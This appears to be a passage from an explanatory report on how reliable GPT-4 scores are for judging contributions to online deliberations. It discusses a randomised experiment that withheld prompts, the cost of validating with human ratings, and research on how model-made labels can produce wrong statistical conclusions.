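The Stanford researchers used GPT-4's scores for this kind of comparison. If a participant has not asked to speak for three minutes, the platform may show an on-screen prompt, such as a question about what someone who disagrees would say. Since 2022 the software has withheld some prompts at random, creating a controlled experiment with 27,899 prompts sent and 5,222 withheld.

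Participants asked to speak within 30 seconds in 10.4% of cases when the prompt appeared and in 6.4% when the software withheld it. This is strong evidence that the prompts work, and it does not depend on GPT-4, because the platform logs every request.

It is harder to tell whether people who speak after a prompt have anything worthwhile to add. GPT-4 scored their contributions slightly higher than those made when a prompt was withheld.

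| Criterion | Difference in GPT-4's average score | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | +0.05 | ±0.16 |
| Novelty | +0.07 | ±0.11 |
| Expansion | +0.03 | ±0.09 |
| Potential | +0.03 | ±0.08 |

The margins are estimates based on 2,625 contributions after prompts, 301 after withheld prompts, and the spread of GPT-4's scores in "Shaping Our Future" and the two events on virtual reality. All four differences could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with a small improvement and with a drop of about 0.1 points in justification.

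The effect on the extra contributions that prompts produce could be larger than the averages suggest. Judging by the withheld prompts, about three in five of the contributions made after a prompt would have happened anyway. If the average justification score fell by 0.11 points, the extra contributions would have to be nearly 0.3 points worse. *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* concludes that prompts bring out more ideas without lowering quality, and the scores do rule out a large loss if GPT-4 judged both sets of contributions by the same standard.

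Nobody checked whether GPT-4's error differed between prompted and unprompted contributions. Withholding the prompt at random makes the participants in the two groups similar, but the prompt may change what they say. A reply to a question about opponents' views might contain more hypothetical arguments and fewer personal examples, and GPT-4 could be stricter than people about one of these. The 0.41-point gap between men and women on novelty may have been chance, but a gap a quarter of that size between prompted and unprompted contributions would be larger than any of the four differences in the table.

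The researchers also compared the prompted and other contributions of each of 607 participants in "Shaping Our Future" and the two events on virtual reality. The average difference in justification was −0.01 (interval −0.11 to +0.09). This comparison removes any error that GPT-4 makes consistently about a particular speaker, such as one caused by dialect, but not an error about the kind of remark that a prompt produces.

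Human ratings could settle the question only at great expense. If the differences between human and model scores have a standard deviation of 1.0, the number of rated contributions needed in each group for a margin d is

n = 2 × (1.96 × 1.0 / d)²

| Margin for the difference between groups | Human-rated contributions in each group |
|---|---|
| ±0.30 | 85 |
| ±0.20 | 192 |
| ±0.10 | 768 |
| ±0.05 | 3,073 |

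Confirming a difference of 0.05 to within 0.05 would therefore take about 3,000 human-rated contributions in each group. With three raters per contribution, each taking three minutes and paid $16 an hour, this would cost roughly $14,400. The existing data are also too few, because only 301 contributions followed a withheld prompt. To collect 3,000, the platform would have to withhold more than 50,000 prompts. Rating about 200 contributions from each group is more realistic and would show whether GPT-4 treats the two groups differently by more than about 0.2 points.

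### How often model-made labels lead to wrong conclusions

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann and colleagues measured how often such comparisons go wrong. They had 18 models label the texts from 37 tasks in published social science studies. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels gave a different result from the human labels on whether there was a significant difference, or on its direction.

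The error rate, weighted equally between cases with and without a real difference, was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, indicated a difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none. It missed 32% of the real differences and got the direction of another 4% wrong. Even when it found a real difference in the right direction, its estimate of the size was off by about 40% on average.

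In one task, labels with an F1 score of 0.96 still led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time. High agreement among human raters did not predict a low error rate, and passing the alternative annotator test did not guarantee one. Results close to the significance threshold were the least reliable.

Researchers can also get the answer they want through their choice of model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. They can guard against this by settling on the model and prompt before looking at the results.

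These figures probably overstate the risk with current models, since the study tested no model newer than GPT-4o. But the study used categories, such as topic or ideology, and kept only texts on which the human annotators agreed. Argument quality has no such clear labels, so the risk could be higher when models grade it.

Human labels helped most when the researchers used them alone. With 100 randomly chosen human labels and no model, false differences appeared in about 10% of cases. Adding uncorrected model labels for all the other texts raised this to 30–38%. DSL and a similar method reduced false differences again, but missed real differences more often, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall error rate was about 20%, lower than for any method that used a model.

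Baumann and colleagues conclude that collecting human labels matters more than sophisticated corrections, though there is also evidence that corrected estimates are more precise than human labels alone. The studies measured different things. Egami and colleagues measured how far an estimate was from the truth, while Baumann and colleagues checked whether it was statistically significant. Estimates from small samples often aren't significant, with or without a model. If people label 50 texts in each of two groups, the difference between two shares near 50% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so most real differences will look insignificant.

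Readers can also recognise a missed difference more easily than a false one, provided the researcher publishes the interval. They can see from "a difference of 8 points, plus or minus 20" that the study was too small. Uncorrected model labels for thousands of texts might give "12 points, plus or minus 2", and readers could not tell from that result that the model had created the difference.
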